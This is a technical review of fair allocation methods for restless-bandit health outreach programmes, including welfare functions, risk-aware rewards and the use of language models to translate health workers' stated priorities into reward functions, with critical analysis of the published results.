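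Equal access and equal results can also call for different decisions about the same group. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (2025) plans outreach to people in Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The method sets a separate safety threshold for each group, and the planner has to choose whether the thresholds equalise the share of situations that count as safe across groups or limit the rate of harm within each group's safe situations. If one group has higher risks, equal shares will usually leave it with more harm.

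### Dividing the budget between groups

Programmes often care about differences between groups, such as age groups or districts, more than about differences between individuals. Killian and colleagues introduced *equitable restless bandits* for this purpose. The planner first divides the budget B between groups, and then phones the people with the highest Whittle indices within each group. If $V_g(b_g)$ is the total reward that group g can earn with $b_g$ calls per step, the problem is

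$$\max_{b_1,\dots,b_G}\ f\big(V_1(b_1),\dots,V_G(b_G)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{g}b_g=B,$$

where f is the social welfare function.

They illustrate it with two groups and two calls. Group 1 earns $V_1=2b+1$ from b calls, and group 2 earns $V_2=4(b+1)$.

| Calls to groups 1 and 2 | Outcomes | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 and 12 | **13** | 12 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 8 | 11 | **24** | 3 |
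| 2 and 0 | 5 and 4 | 9 | 20 | **4** |

A planner who maximises the sum gives both calls to group 2, which gains 4 from each. The planner would give one call to each group under Nash welfare, and both to group 1 under maximin.

For maximin, Killian and colleagues use a *water-filling* algorithm, which assigns calls one at a time, each to the group currently doing worst. Without calls the outcomes are 1 and 4, so the first call goes to group 1, whose outcome rises to 3. Group 1 is still behind, so it gets the second call too. The algorithm works for any outcomes that never fall when a group gets more calls.

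For Nash welfare, a *greedy* algorithm gives each call to the group whose outcome it would multiply by the most. The first call would multiply group 1's outcome by 3 and group 2's by 2, so group 1 gets it. A second call to group 1 would multiply its outcome by only 1.67, so the next call goes to group 2, whose outcome it would still double. The greedy method finds the best split if each further call to a group adds no more than the one before.

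Calculating $V_g$ exactly is as hard as solving a restless bandit exactly, so both algorithms instead use the ceiling from Whittle's looser problem. Killian and colleagues prove that this ceiling has the diminishing returns the greedy method needs. But their bound on the error is weak. For 200 identical people and 60 calls per step, it allows an error of up to 70% of the largest reward anyone could conceivably earn. The evidence that the substitution works therefore comes mainly from their simulations.

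Uncorrected Nash welfare favours small groups. Suppose one group has 10 people and another has 100, and each person has 5 engaged weeks if not called and 6 if called. A first call raises the small group's total from 50 to 51 weeks (2%), but the large group's from 500 to 501 (0.2%). With 11 calls, the greedy algorithm selects everyone in the small group and only one person in the large group, although all of them would benefit equally.

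Using each group's average outcome does not help, because dividing by group size changes every product by the same factor and so does not change the best split. Killian and colleagues instead copy randomly chosen members of the smaller groups until all the groups are equally large. They then find the best split and scale each group's budget back to its true size. In the example, this would give the small group one call and the large group ten. The correction relies on a conjecture, which their experiments supported, that a group's reward grows roughly in proportion when its size and budget grow together.

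These objectives also require more of the reward than a sum does. Adding 10 points to both groups' outcomes would not change which allocation has the largest sum, but it would change the three products to 242, 234 and 210, and Nash welfare would then give both calls to group 2. The programme therefore has to decide what counts as zero. Multiplying group 1's outcomes by 10 does not change the Nash choice but reverses the maximin choice, because group 2 then falls behind, so maximin makes sense only if a point means the same thing in every group.

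### What the simulations found

Killian and colleagues compared their methods with the ordinary Whittle index in three simulated programmes. They measured inequality by the Gini index of the groups' average outcomes, which is 0 when all groups do equally well. They ran each simulation 25 times, for 20 steps each time.

| Simulation | People | Contacts per step | Groups | Reduction in inequality | Effect on total reward |
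|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100 | 20 | 5 | 20 times lower with maximin, 10 times with corrected Nash welfare | Almost none |
| Maternal health | 200 | 60 | 3, by response to calls | 2 to 4 times lower | At most 15% lower |
| Diabetes, blood sugar only | 300 | 75 | 6, by age and sex | 1.5 times lower with maximin | Almost none |
| Diabetes, blood sugar and enrolment equally | 300 | 75 | 6, by age and sex | 2.5 times lower with maximin | Almost none |

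In the synthetic programme, maximin worked well with 20 contacts per step but wasted many of them with 33. Three of the five groups respond strongly to a contact and do badly without one. People in the other two have a 40% chance of being in the good state at every step, whatever the planner does. By a rough calculation from the published probabilities, about 18 contacts per step are enough to bring the responsive groups up to 40%. Beyond that point, the groups that cannot benefit are the worst off, so maximin gives them all the remaining contacts, which is nearly half of the budget when there are 33. Corrected Nash welfare avoids this because a contact multiplies those groups' outcomes by exactly 1 and so does not raise the total welfare score.

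These results show that allocations can be made more equal with little loss of total reward, but the loss may be larger in practice. The planner knew every transition probability, and the maternal-health simulation had enough calls for 30% of the mothers each week, compared with 3% in ARMMAN's 2021 trial. A Gini index "20 times lower" could also mean a fall from 0.2 to 0.01 or one from 0.02 to 0.001, which would matter much less. Inequality within each group can remain large, because staff still choose people within a group by their index.

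A programme that must estimate the probabilities could misjudge how many calls each group needs. Verma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits*, address this by combining the group objective with decision-focused learning. They report much greater equality with a small loss of total reward on synthetic data and a large real-world dataset.

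### Rewards that protect the patients doing worst

An earlier example valued the planner's belief about a patient at its square root, which favours patients who have probably stopped their medicine. Mate, Perrault and Tambe (2021), in *Risk-Aware Interventions in Public Health*, allow any increasing function ρ(x) of the belief x. They tried two much steeper curves:

$$\rho(x)=-e^{20(1-x)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\rho(x)=e^{20x}.$$

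The first curve is steep at the bottom, so it gives priority to patients who have very probably stopped. Raising x from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the reward about 1.2 million times as much as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9, so a planner with this reward behaves almost like one using maximin. The second curve is steep at the top, which suits a health worker who would rather be confident that some patients will complete their treatment than have everyone take part of it, since tuberculosis treatment may work only if patients miss few doses.

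Mate and colleagues call the first curve "risk-seeking" and the second "risk-averse", the reverse of the usual meaning in economics. In economics, a planner who prefers a certain belief of 0.5 to an even chance of 0 or 1 is risk-averse, and the first curve produces this preference.

They simulated 100 tuberculosis patients over a 180-day treatment, with 20 calls a day. The first row of the table uses the first curve, with probabilities drawn from adherence records in Mumbai. The second row uses the second curve, with invented probabilities.

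| Number of patients | Random calls | One-step rule | Ordinary index | Index with curved reward | Everyone called daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherent on under 5% of days | 8.0 | 12.0 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Adherent on over 90% of days | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 20.0 | 79.0 |

The ordinary index left more patients with almost no treatment than random calls did. The first curve halved that number, which is 90% of the reduction that daily calls to everyone would have achieved. The second curve greatly increased the number of patients who took nearly all of their medicine, but it raised average adherence only 64% as much as the ordinary index did.

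The proofs in the paper offer little support for such extreme curves. They guarantee that an index exists only if the steepest part of the curve is not much steeper than the flattest part. For a patient with woman A's probabilities and a discount factor of 0.9, the steepest part could be at most 8% steeper. The curves in the experiments are about 485 million times steeper at one end than at the other. An index may still exist, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the evidence for these rewards comes from the simulations.

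A curved reward encourages the planner to help patients who are doing badly, but it doesn't guarantee any patient a call. It also doesn't depend on how many calls a patient has already had.

### Why fixed weights are not enough

It might seem that a programme could get any fair allocation by giving each group's members a suitable weight and using the ordinary index. The example with two groups shows why this fails. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights and b the number of calls to group 1. The weighted total is

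$$w_1(2b+1)+4w_2(3-b),$$

which changes by $2w_1-4w_2$ with every call moved to group 1. If $w_1$ is less than twice $w_2$, the planner gives both calls to group 2. If it is more than twice $w_2$, both go to group 1. If it is exactly twice $w_2$, all three splits score 14, and the planner has no reason to prefer the equal one. No pair of weights singles out the split that Nash welfare chooses. Tossing a coin between the two extremes would also give average outcomes of 3 and 8, but in any single run one group would get both calls.

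Fixed weights keep the value of one group's gain relative to another's constant, while a fairness objective changes it as the groups' outcomes change. Nash welfare in effect weights a small gain to a group by 1 divided by that group's outcome, and maximin gives weight only to the worst-off group. When each further call to a group achieves less than the last, some set of fixed weights usually leads to the fair split. But the planner has to know the groups' final outcomes to find those weights, and the weights stop being right when the budget or people's prospects change.

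Raman and colleagues extend restless bandits to rewards that are not sums over individuals. Their total reward includes a term that depends on the whole set of people contacted in a step, with each further contact adding less. In their food-rescue example, this term is the probability that at least one volunteer accepts,

$$1-\prod_{i}\big(1-a_i\,p_i(s_i)\big),$$

where $p_i(s_i)$ is the chance that volunteer i accepts.

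Raman and colleagues first try giving each person a separate score, based either on what that person would contribute alone or on their average contribution across many possible sets. Both methods can fail when people's contributions overlap. In an example from the paper, the planner may choose two of four people, who cover the topics {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The first two score highest alone, but together they cover only three topics, while the last two cover all four. The researchers therefore also recalculate the scores after each choice. Once the planner has picked the first person, the second adds nothing and the fourth adds topic 4, so the planner picks the fourth and covers all four topics.

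This method could reward spreading each week's calls across groups. If the reward were the sum of the square roots of the number of calls to each group, two calls to one group would earn 1.41 points and one call to each of two groups would earn 2. But this would equalise calls, not outcomes. Fairness between outcomes depends on what happens to each group over the whole programme, while Raman and colleagues' reward is calculated one step at a time. To account for outcomes, the planner would have to add each group's running total to the state, which would make the decisions about each person depend on one another again.

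Sharma and Meshram (2026), in *Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling*, keep the index and adjust it as outcomes come in. They guarantee each group a minimum long-run completion rate and enforce it with a *virtual queue*, in effect a running tally of how far the group has fallen behind. Unlike a fixed weight, this lets the group's priority change from step to step. In numerical examples of scheduling jobs with deadlines, the method treated groups more equally than both the ordinary index and a version that equalised access. It also reduced profit, though by less when there was more capacity. If the same holds for health programmes, fairness will reduce the total benefit most where calls are scarcest.

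## Can a language model turn a stated priority into a reward function?

Before a programme can apply a fairness rule, someone has to decide which groups to prioritise, and that decision changes over time. Behari and colleagues describe ARMMAN moving into new regions, where different groups of women are underserved. In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2025) give the examples of favouring older patients during flu season and reaching more people in rural areas.

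Health workers can state such priorities in words, but the planner needs numerical weights. Setting these by hand is slow because a weight's effect can be seen only in the resulting policy. Someone has to choose a weight, recompute the policy, simulate it, check who gains and try again, then repeat the process when the priority changes.

Some researchers instead infer the reward from experts' past decisions. Behari and colleagues tried to automate the trial and error with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can write prose and computer code.

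### How the Decision-Language Model works

In their system, the Decision-Language Model, a person writes only the instruction, for example to favour the oldest women slightly while still prioritising everyone. The rest is automatic:

1. The system puts the instruction into a prompt, with a list of the features recorded for each woman (such as age, language, schooling, income and who owns the phone), some rules for the code and one worked example.
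2. The language model writes candidate reward functions, each a single line of Python code with a short explanation.
3. For each candidate, the system trains a policy to earn as much of that reward as it can in a simulation of the programme.
4. The system runs each policy and calculates what share of all engaged weeks came from each age group, income bracket, language group and so on.
5. The language model compares these shares with the instruction and picks the candidate that fits best.
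6. The system adds the chosen candidate to the prompt and asks for new ones.

In the experiments, the language model wrote two candidate reward functions in each of two rounds. A bandit policy, not the model, chose whom to phone each week. Because the model's output was a formula, staff could read it and compare it with what they had asked for.

Let F(π) measure how well a policy π serves what the person meant. The aim is to find the reward R whose best policy scores highest on F:

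$$\max_{R}\ F(\pi_R),\qquad \pi_R=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\sum_{i}R(s_{i,t},z_i)\right],$$

where $z_i$ stands for woman i's features and π must respect the weekly budget. The system has no access to F during the search.

### The test with sixteen instructions

Behari and colleagues built their simulation from seven weeks of ARMMAN's records on 7,668 mothers, about a fifth of whom had received a call. The paper dates the data to January 2022, but all three figures match a group in the 2021 trial. The researchers wrote 16 instructions and, for each, a hidden reward to serve as F. They used Google's Gemini Pro as the language model and ran each instruction 200 times, each time with a sample of 48 women.

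If V is the number of points that a policy earns under the hidden reward, its score is

$$\frac{V-V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{intended}}-V_{\text{random}}}.$$

Random calls therefore score 0, and a policy trained directly on the hidden reward scores 1. On average, the default reward scored 0.57, Gemini's first attempt 0.87 and the refined version 0.93. The 16 scores in the paper's appendix average slightly lower, at 0.85 for the first attempt and 0.92 after refinement. The table gives five of them.

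| Group to favour | Default reward | First attempt | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest women | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Women who do not own their phone | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Youngest and oldest women | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Women with little education | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| "Technically challenged" women | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The refined version beat the default reward on all 16 instructions and scored at least 0.9 on 11 of them. Refinement raised the score significantly for eight instructions. The paper tested only for improvements, but the same p-values, read in the other direction, show that refinement significantly lowered the score for two instructions, including the one about the youngest and oldest women. When the researchers also told Gemini to reason step by step, the average scores were lower, at about 0.83 before refinement and 0.85 after it.

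### Two rewards beside the intended ones

The next table shows rewards that Gemini wrote for two of the instructions. Here s is 1 in an engaged week and 0 otherwise, and each bracketed condition equals 1 if true and 0 if false.

| | Oldest women | "Technically challenged" women |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.1s + 2s × (oldest) | 0.1s + 2s × (husband's or family's phone) |
| First attempt | 0.6s + 0.4s × (oldest) | 0.1s + 1.5s × (illiterate, or husband's phone, or prefers evening calls) |
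| After refinement | s + 0.2s × (oldest) | 0.1s + 2s × (husband's phone, and enrolled through an NGO, ARMMAN or a PHC) |

For the oldest women, Gemini chose the right feature but weighted it very differently from the intended reward. Its refined reward values a week of engagement by one of the oldest women at 1.2 times a week by anyone else, while the intended reward values it at 21 times. The instruction was to focus "slightly" on the oldest women, so Gemini's weight is arguably the better reading.

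The full instruction in the last column asked the model to infer which women might have technical difficulty reaching the phone. The researchers meant women whose phone belongs to their husband or family. Gemini's first attempt also favoured illiterate women and those who prefer evening calls. The refined version dropped these groups but also left out women who use a family phone. Its enrolment condition probably changes nothing, because the three enrolment routes it includes cover everyone in the paper's worked examples.

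Across all runs for this instruction, only 4% of the features in Gemini's first attempts, and 6% after refinement, also appeared in the intended reward. Refinement could not help much when neither candidate was right. In one example, Gemini chose a formula that mainly favoured women under 31 and Gujarati speakers over a muddled one that included both kinds of borrowed phone. Women with borrowed phones accounted for 66.2% of engaged weeks under the chosen formula and 65.3% under the rejected one, a difference that could easily be chance with 48 women.

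Yet the refined rewards for this instruction scored 0.92 on average. The instruction about women who do not own their phone shows a similar mismatch, with a score of 0.97 although the refined rewards contained only 17% of the intended features. Behari and colleagues suggest that Gemini found other features that correlate with the intended ones. A simpler explanation may be that the list also has a feature for women who do own their phone. A reward for women without that feature would favour exactly the right group but would not count as a match.

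### Whether the hidden rewards were a fair test

The worked example in the prompt made the test easier. In it, the request is for a reward that favours women who are both older and richer, and the answer is 0.1 points for each engaged week plus 2 more for the favoured group. All 16 hidden rewards have the same form and the same two numbers, so Gemini could match most of them exactly by copying the example and changing the features. The high scores show that Gemini could usually pick suitable features from a list, but they are weak evidence that it could judge how large a weight should be.

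Some of the hidden rewards are also debatable. One instruction favours women who probably work early in the morning and late at night, but its hidden reward favours those who prefer calls between 8:30 and 10:30 in the morning or between 12:30 and 3:30 in the afternoon. No obvious reading of the instruction leads to those two time slots. For "low education", the hidden reward counts only illiterate women, so a reward that also favoured women with a few years of school would score lower, even though that is a reasonable interpretation. The low-education instruction had the lowest refined score.

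The age data look doubtful too. In one worked example, the "oldest" women, aged 51 to 60, account for about 30% of all engaged weeks, although pregnant women and new mothers are unlikely to be that old. Mislabelled ages would not affect the test of whether Gemini picks the feature with the right label, but they would matter in a real programme.

A score near 1 therefore means agreement with one interpretation, which the system's designers wrote. The researchers worked with ARMMAN to choose realistic instructions, but a stronger test would have health workers write the instructions themselves and judge whether the resulting contact lists match what they meant.

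### How the feedback can mislead

In each round, the language model chooses between candidates by looking at each group's share of all engaged weeks. A group's share can rise because the other groups lose engaged weeks. In this invented example, the instruction is to favour one group, and the last column gives the points under a hidden reward like those in the test.

| Policy | Engaged weeks, favoured group | Engaged weeks, everyone else | Favoured group's share | Points |
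|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 40 | 60 | 40% | 90 |
| Candidate 1 | 44 | 66 | 40% | 99 |
| Candidate 2 | 38 | 38 | 50% | 83.6 |

Candidate 1 helps everyone but leaves the shares the same as under the default reward. Candidate 2 harms both groups but appears to follow the instruction best, so a language model given only the shares would probably choose it.

The high scores suggest that this seldom happened in the test, but a programme has no hidden reward to check against and could miss it. Reporting the number of engaged weeks in each group, alongside the figures for the default reward, would remove the problem. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues use a version of the system that reports each group's total.

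Six of the 16 instructions favour women with two traits at once, such as middle-aged Marathi speakers, but the feedback lists each trait separately. If Marathi speakers account for half of the engaged weeks and middle-aged women for half, women with both traits could account for anywhere from none to half. The language model therefore cannot use these figures to determine whether a candidate has reached the right women.

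Behari and colleagues also support refinement with a proof that a neural network of the kind used in language models could find the best weights on a grid of possible weights. The number of trials needed is proportional to the number of relevant features times the number of values on the grid. The proof establishes that such a network exists, but not that Gemini works this way, and four candidates allow only a small search.

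The proof also assumes that a reward never looks worse when all its weights move closer to the intended ones. This conflicts with the policy depending only on the ratios of rewards. Suppose the intended weights are 0.1 for everyone and 2 more for the favoured group. Doubling them to 0.2 and 4 gives the same policy. Weights of 0.2 and 2 are closer to the intended numbers, so the assumption implies that they must look at least as good as the doubled weights. But they value a favoured woman's engaged week at 11 times that of a woman outside the group, instead of 21 times, which can change the contact list.

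### What the simulation leaves out

The system refined and tested its rewards in the same simulation, with the same transition probabilities, but a real programme has only estimates of those probabilities. The policy that made no calls scored −0.06 on average, barely below random calls, so almost all the benefit in the simulation came from phoning particular women. This suggests that errors in the estimates would matter here. Some of those women may have looked responsive only by chance in a few weeks of records.

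A sample of 48 women is also much smaller than the thousands from whom ARMMAN chose each week. Verma and colleagues ran the system with 2,100 women and found that it handled instructions with several goals poorly and could shift benefits between groups that the instruction did not mention. Asking the language model for a reward only once, without simulation, did worst. They invented the effects of calls in their simulations because the real records contained too few calls.

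Behari and colleagues tested instructions only in English, although ARMMAN's health workers and beneficiaries speak several Indian languages. The researchers did not use the system to allocate real calls. They intend it only for additional calls set aside for underserved groups. Every woman would still receive the automated messages and be able to request a call.

### A tool for health workers

In *PRIORITY2REWARD*, Verma, Nguyen and colleagues built a version that health workers could use directly. A health worker types a priority into a web page, and Gemini Pro proposes four rewards. The tool simulates each reward 10 times for 2,100 women, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. Separate charts show how calls and engagement are distributed across groups. Both charts include the default reward's results, which Behari and colleagues' feedback left out, so the health worker can see what the priority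 would change before anyone acts on it.

The original system was too slow for this, because it trained a new policy for every candidate and could not handle more than a few hundred women. PRIORITY2REWARD uses the Whittle index instead. It also stores each index it computes for reuse, since formulas that look different often give most women the same reward. Together these changes made the system about five times faster.

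With two states, a positive weight multiplies a woman's index. The programme could therefore compute the default indices once and multiply them by the weights for any new reward, so only the simulations would take time.

The paper describes a demonstration and reports no trial with health workers, so it is unknown whether they would understand the charts, notice a reward that doesn't match their instruction, or agree about what to ask for. The charts also depend on the predicted effects of calls, so a reward could look good to staff but work only in the simulation.

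### Training a small model to write rewards

Many non-profits cannot send sensitive data to a company's language model, and smaller models they could run themselves are worse at refining their own answers. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* therefore trains a small open model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, to write a good reward function at the first attempt. The training method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same instruction to make the model more likely to produce the better answer in each pair and less likely to produce the other.

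OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini provided the preferences, because collecting them from health workers would have cost too much. It first proposed 20 rewards for each of 190 instructions. The researchers then computed the Whittle index policy for every reward, simulated it, and sampled 50 pairs of rewards per instruction, 9,500 in total. GPT-4o-mini compared the two rewards in each pair ten times.

The repeated comparisons show how consistent the judge is. Let q be the share of the ten in which it preferred the first reward. Let $\ell_1$ be the penalty that training would apply to the small model if the first reward were better, and $\ell_2$ the penalty if the second were. Ordinary training minimises $q\ell_1+(1-q)\ell_2$. The robust version replaces q with the value p that makes the total penalty largest, within the range

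$$(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q),$$

where the researchers choose ρ. This moves the label against whichever answer the model currently favours. Suppose the model favours the first reward and ρ = 0.1. If the judge preferred that reward in six of ten comparisons, p falls from 0.6 to 0.45, so training now leans slightly towards the second reward. If the judge preferred it in nine, p falls only from 0.9 to 0.81, and if in all ten, p stays at 1. The model therefore learns less from close calls and more from clear ones.

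The method protects against a judge whose answers vary, but not against one that is consistently wrong. If GPT-4o-mini misreads an instruction the same way ten times, training treats the wrong label as certain. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that when each pair has only one yes-or-no label, the method is identical to ordinary training. They suggest replacing labels of 1 with values slightly below 1, and labels of 0 with values slightly above 0. This makes the model a little less confident about every pair, whether the label is right or wrong.

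The table shows the average points earned under hidden rewards in Behari and colleagues' simulations of 2,100 women with 210 calls a week. For the last column, the researchers corrupted the training data by reversing each preference with a probability of 30%.

| Method | Original preferences | Corrupted preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference optimisation | 5,465 | 5,707 |
| Robust version, best setting | 5,797 | 5,905 |
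| Decision-Language Model with Gemini 2.0, no training | 6,073 | – |

The robust version earned 6% more than ordinary training when both used the original preferences, and 3% more when both used the corrupted ones. Both methods did better with the corrupted preferences, although corruption should have made the results worse. The researchers suggest that the original preferences were already unreliable and that extra noise kept the model from learning their quirks. Random variation could also explain the improvement, since the paper gives no margins of error. The evidence for the robust method is modest, because corruption alone raised the ordinary method's result by 242 points, not much less than the 332 points gained from the robust method.

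The Decision-Language Model still did better than every trained version. In a second evaluation, GPT-4o-mini judged each method's policies against policies based on rewards it had preferred earlier. The Decision-Language Model won 25% of these comparisons, and no trained version won more than 18%.

The small model's advantage is speed, because it writes a reward without running simulations. The Decision-Language Model takes longer as the number of women grows. A careful programme would lose some of the small model's speed advantage, since it would still need to test the new reward in simulation before using it.

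In one published example, the robust model was asked to favour young and elderly women, but the reward it wrote also adds 2 points for women with little schooling. A middle-aged woman with little schooling would earn 3 points for an engaged week, compared with 1 for a middle-aged woman with more schooling. The ordinary method's reward also adds a bonus for low income. The paper correctly presents the robust model's reward as the more cautious of the two, but that reward still includes a priority that nobody requested.

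### Tests with newer models

Gemini Pro, the model in the original test, dates from 2023, and language models have improved greatly since then. No published study appears to have repeated the 16 instructions on the original scale with a model from 2025 or 2026. The work with Gemini 2.0 comes closest, but it reports only average points, without the random and intended policies needed to convert them into scores. Research on the question is also sparse. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) reviews more than 100 papers but lists only two works on translating natural language into rewards, one of them the Decision-Language Model.

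Xiong and Tambe ran the Decision-Language Model with a 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a different simulation with 800 invented mothers of eight types and enough calls for half of them each week. Over five rounds, both total engagement and the favoured group's share of calls swung widely, and engagement collapsed in the round when that share was highest. Using a newer language model was not enough to make the process stable.

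An alternative, VORTEX, keeps the default reward and uses the language model only to generate a small bonus for phoning women with certain traits. The formula in the paper's main text adds the bonus whether or not staff phone the woman, which would leave every decision unchanged, but the appendix applies it only when they do. In one published run with an instruction to favour older mothers, their share of calls rose from 47.6% to 53.3%, and total engagement points fell by 0.7%.

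VORTEX's results were steadier, partly because its prompt suggested bonuses between −0.02 and 0.02 and set a target of 50% of calls for the favoured group, whereas the Decision-Language Model could rewrite the whole reward. However, after VORTEX's first round passed the 50% target, its automatic feedback still included advice to increase the bonus to reach it. Gemini proposed the same bonuses again, so the small changes in the next round's results were due to chance, but the system presented them as information about the trade-off. As described earlier, a bonus for the call itself also encourages staff to keep phoning women who are already listening.

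*Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) also warns that rewards written only from stated preferences can distort a programme's original objective. It adds that turning every piece of expert advice into a number is a bottleneck, even when a language model writes the reward function.

A current model would probably pick the right features more often than Gemini Pro did and make fewer errors in its formulas. It could not tell from "technically challenged" alone which women a particular health worker meant. It could ask before writing a reward, but the Decision-Language Model has no step for asking questions.

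## What happens when priorities conflict or harm people nobody mentioned?

Suppose a health worker asks the programme to prioritise low-income and older beneficiaries. This could mean women who are both poor and older, or poor women and older women as separate groups. A reward that multiplies the two traits suits the first reading, and one that adds them suits the second. The table shows what an engaged week is worth under each reading in an invented programme of 1,000 women.

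| Traits | Women | Product | Sum | One point for either trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income and older | 60 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Low-income only | 240 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Older only | 140 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 560 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product favours the 60 women with both traits and gives the 380 with only one no more priority than women with neither. The sum favours all 440 but counts the 60 twice. Counting them twice makes sense if poverty and age cause separate difficulties, but less sense for poverty and little schooling, which may be two signs of the same disadvantage.

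Language models do not translate "and" into code consistently. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* shows two reward functions written by the same small trained model. When told to favour both young and elderly women, the model rewarded anyone in either age group, since nobody can be in both. When told to prioritise women who prefer midday calls and women registered by an NGO, it rewarded only women with both traits, so a woman registered by an NGO who prefers evening calls gets no extra priority.

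Even when an instruction's meaning is settled, the groups it names compete for the same calls. A choice is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative serves one group better without serving another worse. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues plotted how well each candidate reward served the two groups in an instruction. In the Decision-Language Model, the language model chooses between its own candidates, and it sometimes picked a reward that heavily favoured one group. In many other cases its choice was not Pareto-optimal, and some of those choices left one group worse off than under the default reward.

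### People outside the instruction

A priority can also take calls away from people it does not mention. When Verma and colleagues instructed the Decision-Language Model to favour people with low incomes, the reward it chose increased engagement among low-income mothers and reduced it among the highly educated, because income and education are correlated. Verma and colleagues call this an *unintended shift*.

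Suppose 80% of higher-income women and 20% of low-income women are highly educated. Staff make 50 calls to each income group without regard to education, so 50 of the 100 calls go to highly educated women. A new reward then moves 30 calls from the higher-income group to the low-income group. Highly educated women now get 16 calls in each group, or 32 in total, although the instruction did not mention education.

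The health worker might welcome that result, because highly educated women may need the calls least. To prevent the shift and keep 50 calls for highly educated women, staff would have to give them 34 of the 80 calls in the low-income group instead of 16. The best-educated fifth of poor women would then get over two-fifths of the calls meant for the poor.

Total engagement can also fall if the women given priority respond less to calls than others do. Across 18 instructions, the Decision-Language Model's rewards reduced total engagement by an average of 6.2% compared with the default reward. That total includes weeks in which women would have listened without any calls, so the loss is a larger share of the engagement that the calls add.

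### Taking the choice away from the language model

Verma and colleagues' alternative, the *Social Choice Language Model*, uses a language model to propose rewards and a separate component, the adjudicator, to choose between them. Gemini Pro writes four candidates in each of five rounds. The adjudicator scores all 20 against every clause of the instruction, then combines each candidate's scores using a welfare function that the user has chosen.

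To score the clause about low income, for example, the system first asks the Decision-Language Model for a reward that serves this clause alone. It then simulates each candidate's policy and counts the points that the policy earns under the clause's reward. If $V_i(R)$ is the number of points that candidate R earns for clause i, and $R^*$ is the default reward, the score is

$$s_i(R)=\frac{V_i(R)-V_i(R^*)}{V_i(R^*)}.$$

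A candidate that earns 120 points when the default earns 100 scores 0.2. To reduce computation, another version of the system skips these calculations and has the language model rate each candidate from 1 to 5.

Users can add clauses to protect total engagement or preserve a feature's distribution. For a clause about education, the system uses the *earth mover's distance* to measure how far the distribution of engagement across education levels has shifted from the default. This distance multiplies the amount of engagement moved by the number of levels it moved. Users can also give some clauses more weight than others.

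The welfare functions include Nash welfare and maximin, here applied to clauses instead of groups of people. Suppose three candidates have these scores on two clauses:

| Candidate | Scores | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 and 1 | **10** | 9 | 1 |
| Y | 5 and 4 | 9 | **20** | 4 |
| Z | 4.4 and 4.3 | 8.7 | 18.9 | **4.3** |

X, Y and Z are all Pareto-optimal. Maximising the sum of the scores selects X, maximising their product selects Y, and maximising the lowest score selects Z. The table shows this disagreement, which would stay hidden if a language model chose without explaining why. But by default the clauses count equally, even if one concerns 20 women and the other 500.

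### How much the choice of welfare function matters

The sum, the product and the minimum all belong to one family, the *generalised p-means*. For m scores, the p-mean is

$$f_p(s_1,\dots,s_m)=\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When p = 1, this is the average, which ranks candidates in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0, it ranks them as the product does, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. In the example, X ranks first when p is above about 0.74, Y when p is between about −4.7 and 0.74, and Z when p is below about −4.7.

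Few health workers could say which p they want. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents an algorithm that computes a short list of policies, called a portfolio, that contains a nearly optimal policy for every p up to 1. The algorithm starts with a very low p, finds the best policy for it, and searches for a higher p up to which that policy remains good enough. It then repeats these steps from the new p until it reaches 1.

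In the example, a portfolio containing only Y would achieve at least 90% of the best possible welfare for every p. On ARMMAN's data, Kim and colleagues found that one well-chosen policy achieved at least 92%, and two achieved 98%. A single policy picked at random achieved 48%.

The choice between welfare functions can still matter, because policies with similar welfare can affect groups very differently. Y's sum is 90% of X's, yet the second clause scores 4 under Y and 1 under X. The portfolio is useful mainly because staff can compare a few policies by their effects on each group, without having to discuss p.

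### What errors in the scores can do

Simulated scores are noisy, so the adjudicator may pick the wrong candidate. Verma and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss. Suppose every measured score lies between α and 1/α times the true score, for some α between 0 and 1. Let f be a candidate's true welfare and $\tilde f$ its measured welfare. If the adjudicator picks $\tilde R$ but the best candidate is $R^{\dagger}$, then

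$$f(\tilde R)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\tilde f(\tilde R)\ \ge\ \alpha\,\tilde f(R^{\dagger})\ \ge\ \alpha^2 f(R^{\dagger}).$$

The middle step holds because $\tilde R$ had the highest measured welfare. The loss is therefore at most a fraction 1 − α² of the best candidate's welfare, or 19% when α = 0.9.

The scores are changes from the default, however, so a small error in a simulated total can be a large error in a score. Suppose the default earns 100 points and a candidate truly earns 110, but the simulation gives the candidate 105. The total is off by less than 5%, but the score is half what it should be, 0.05 instead of 0.10. With α = 0.5, the bound allows a loss of 75%.

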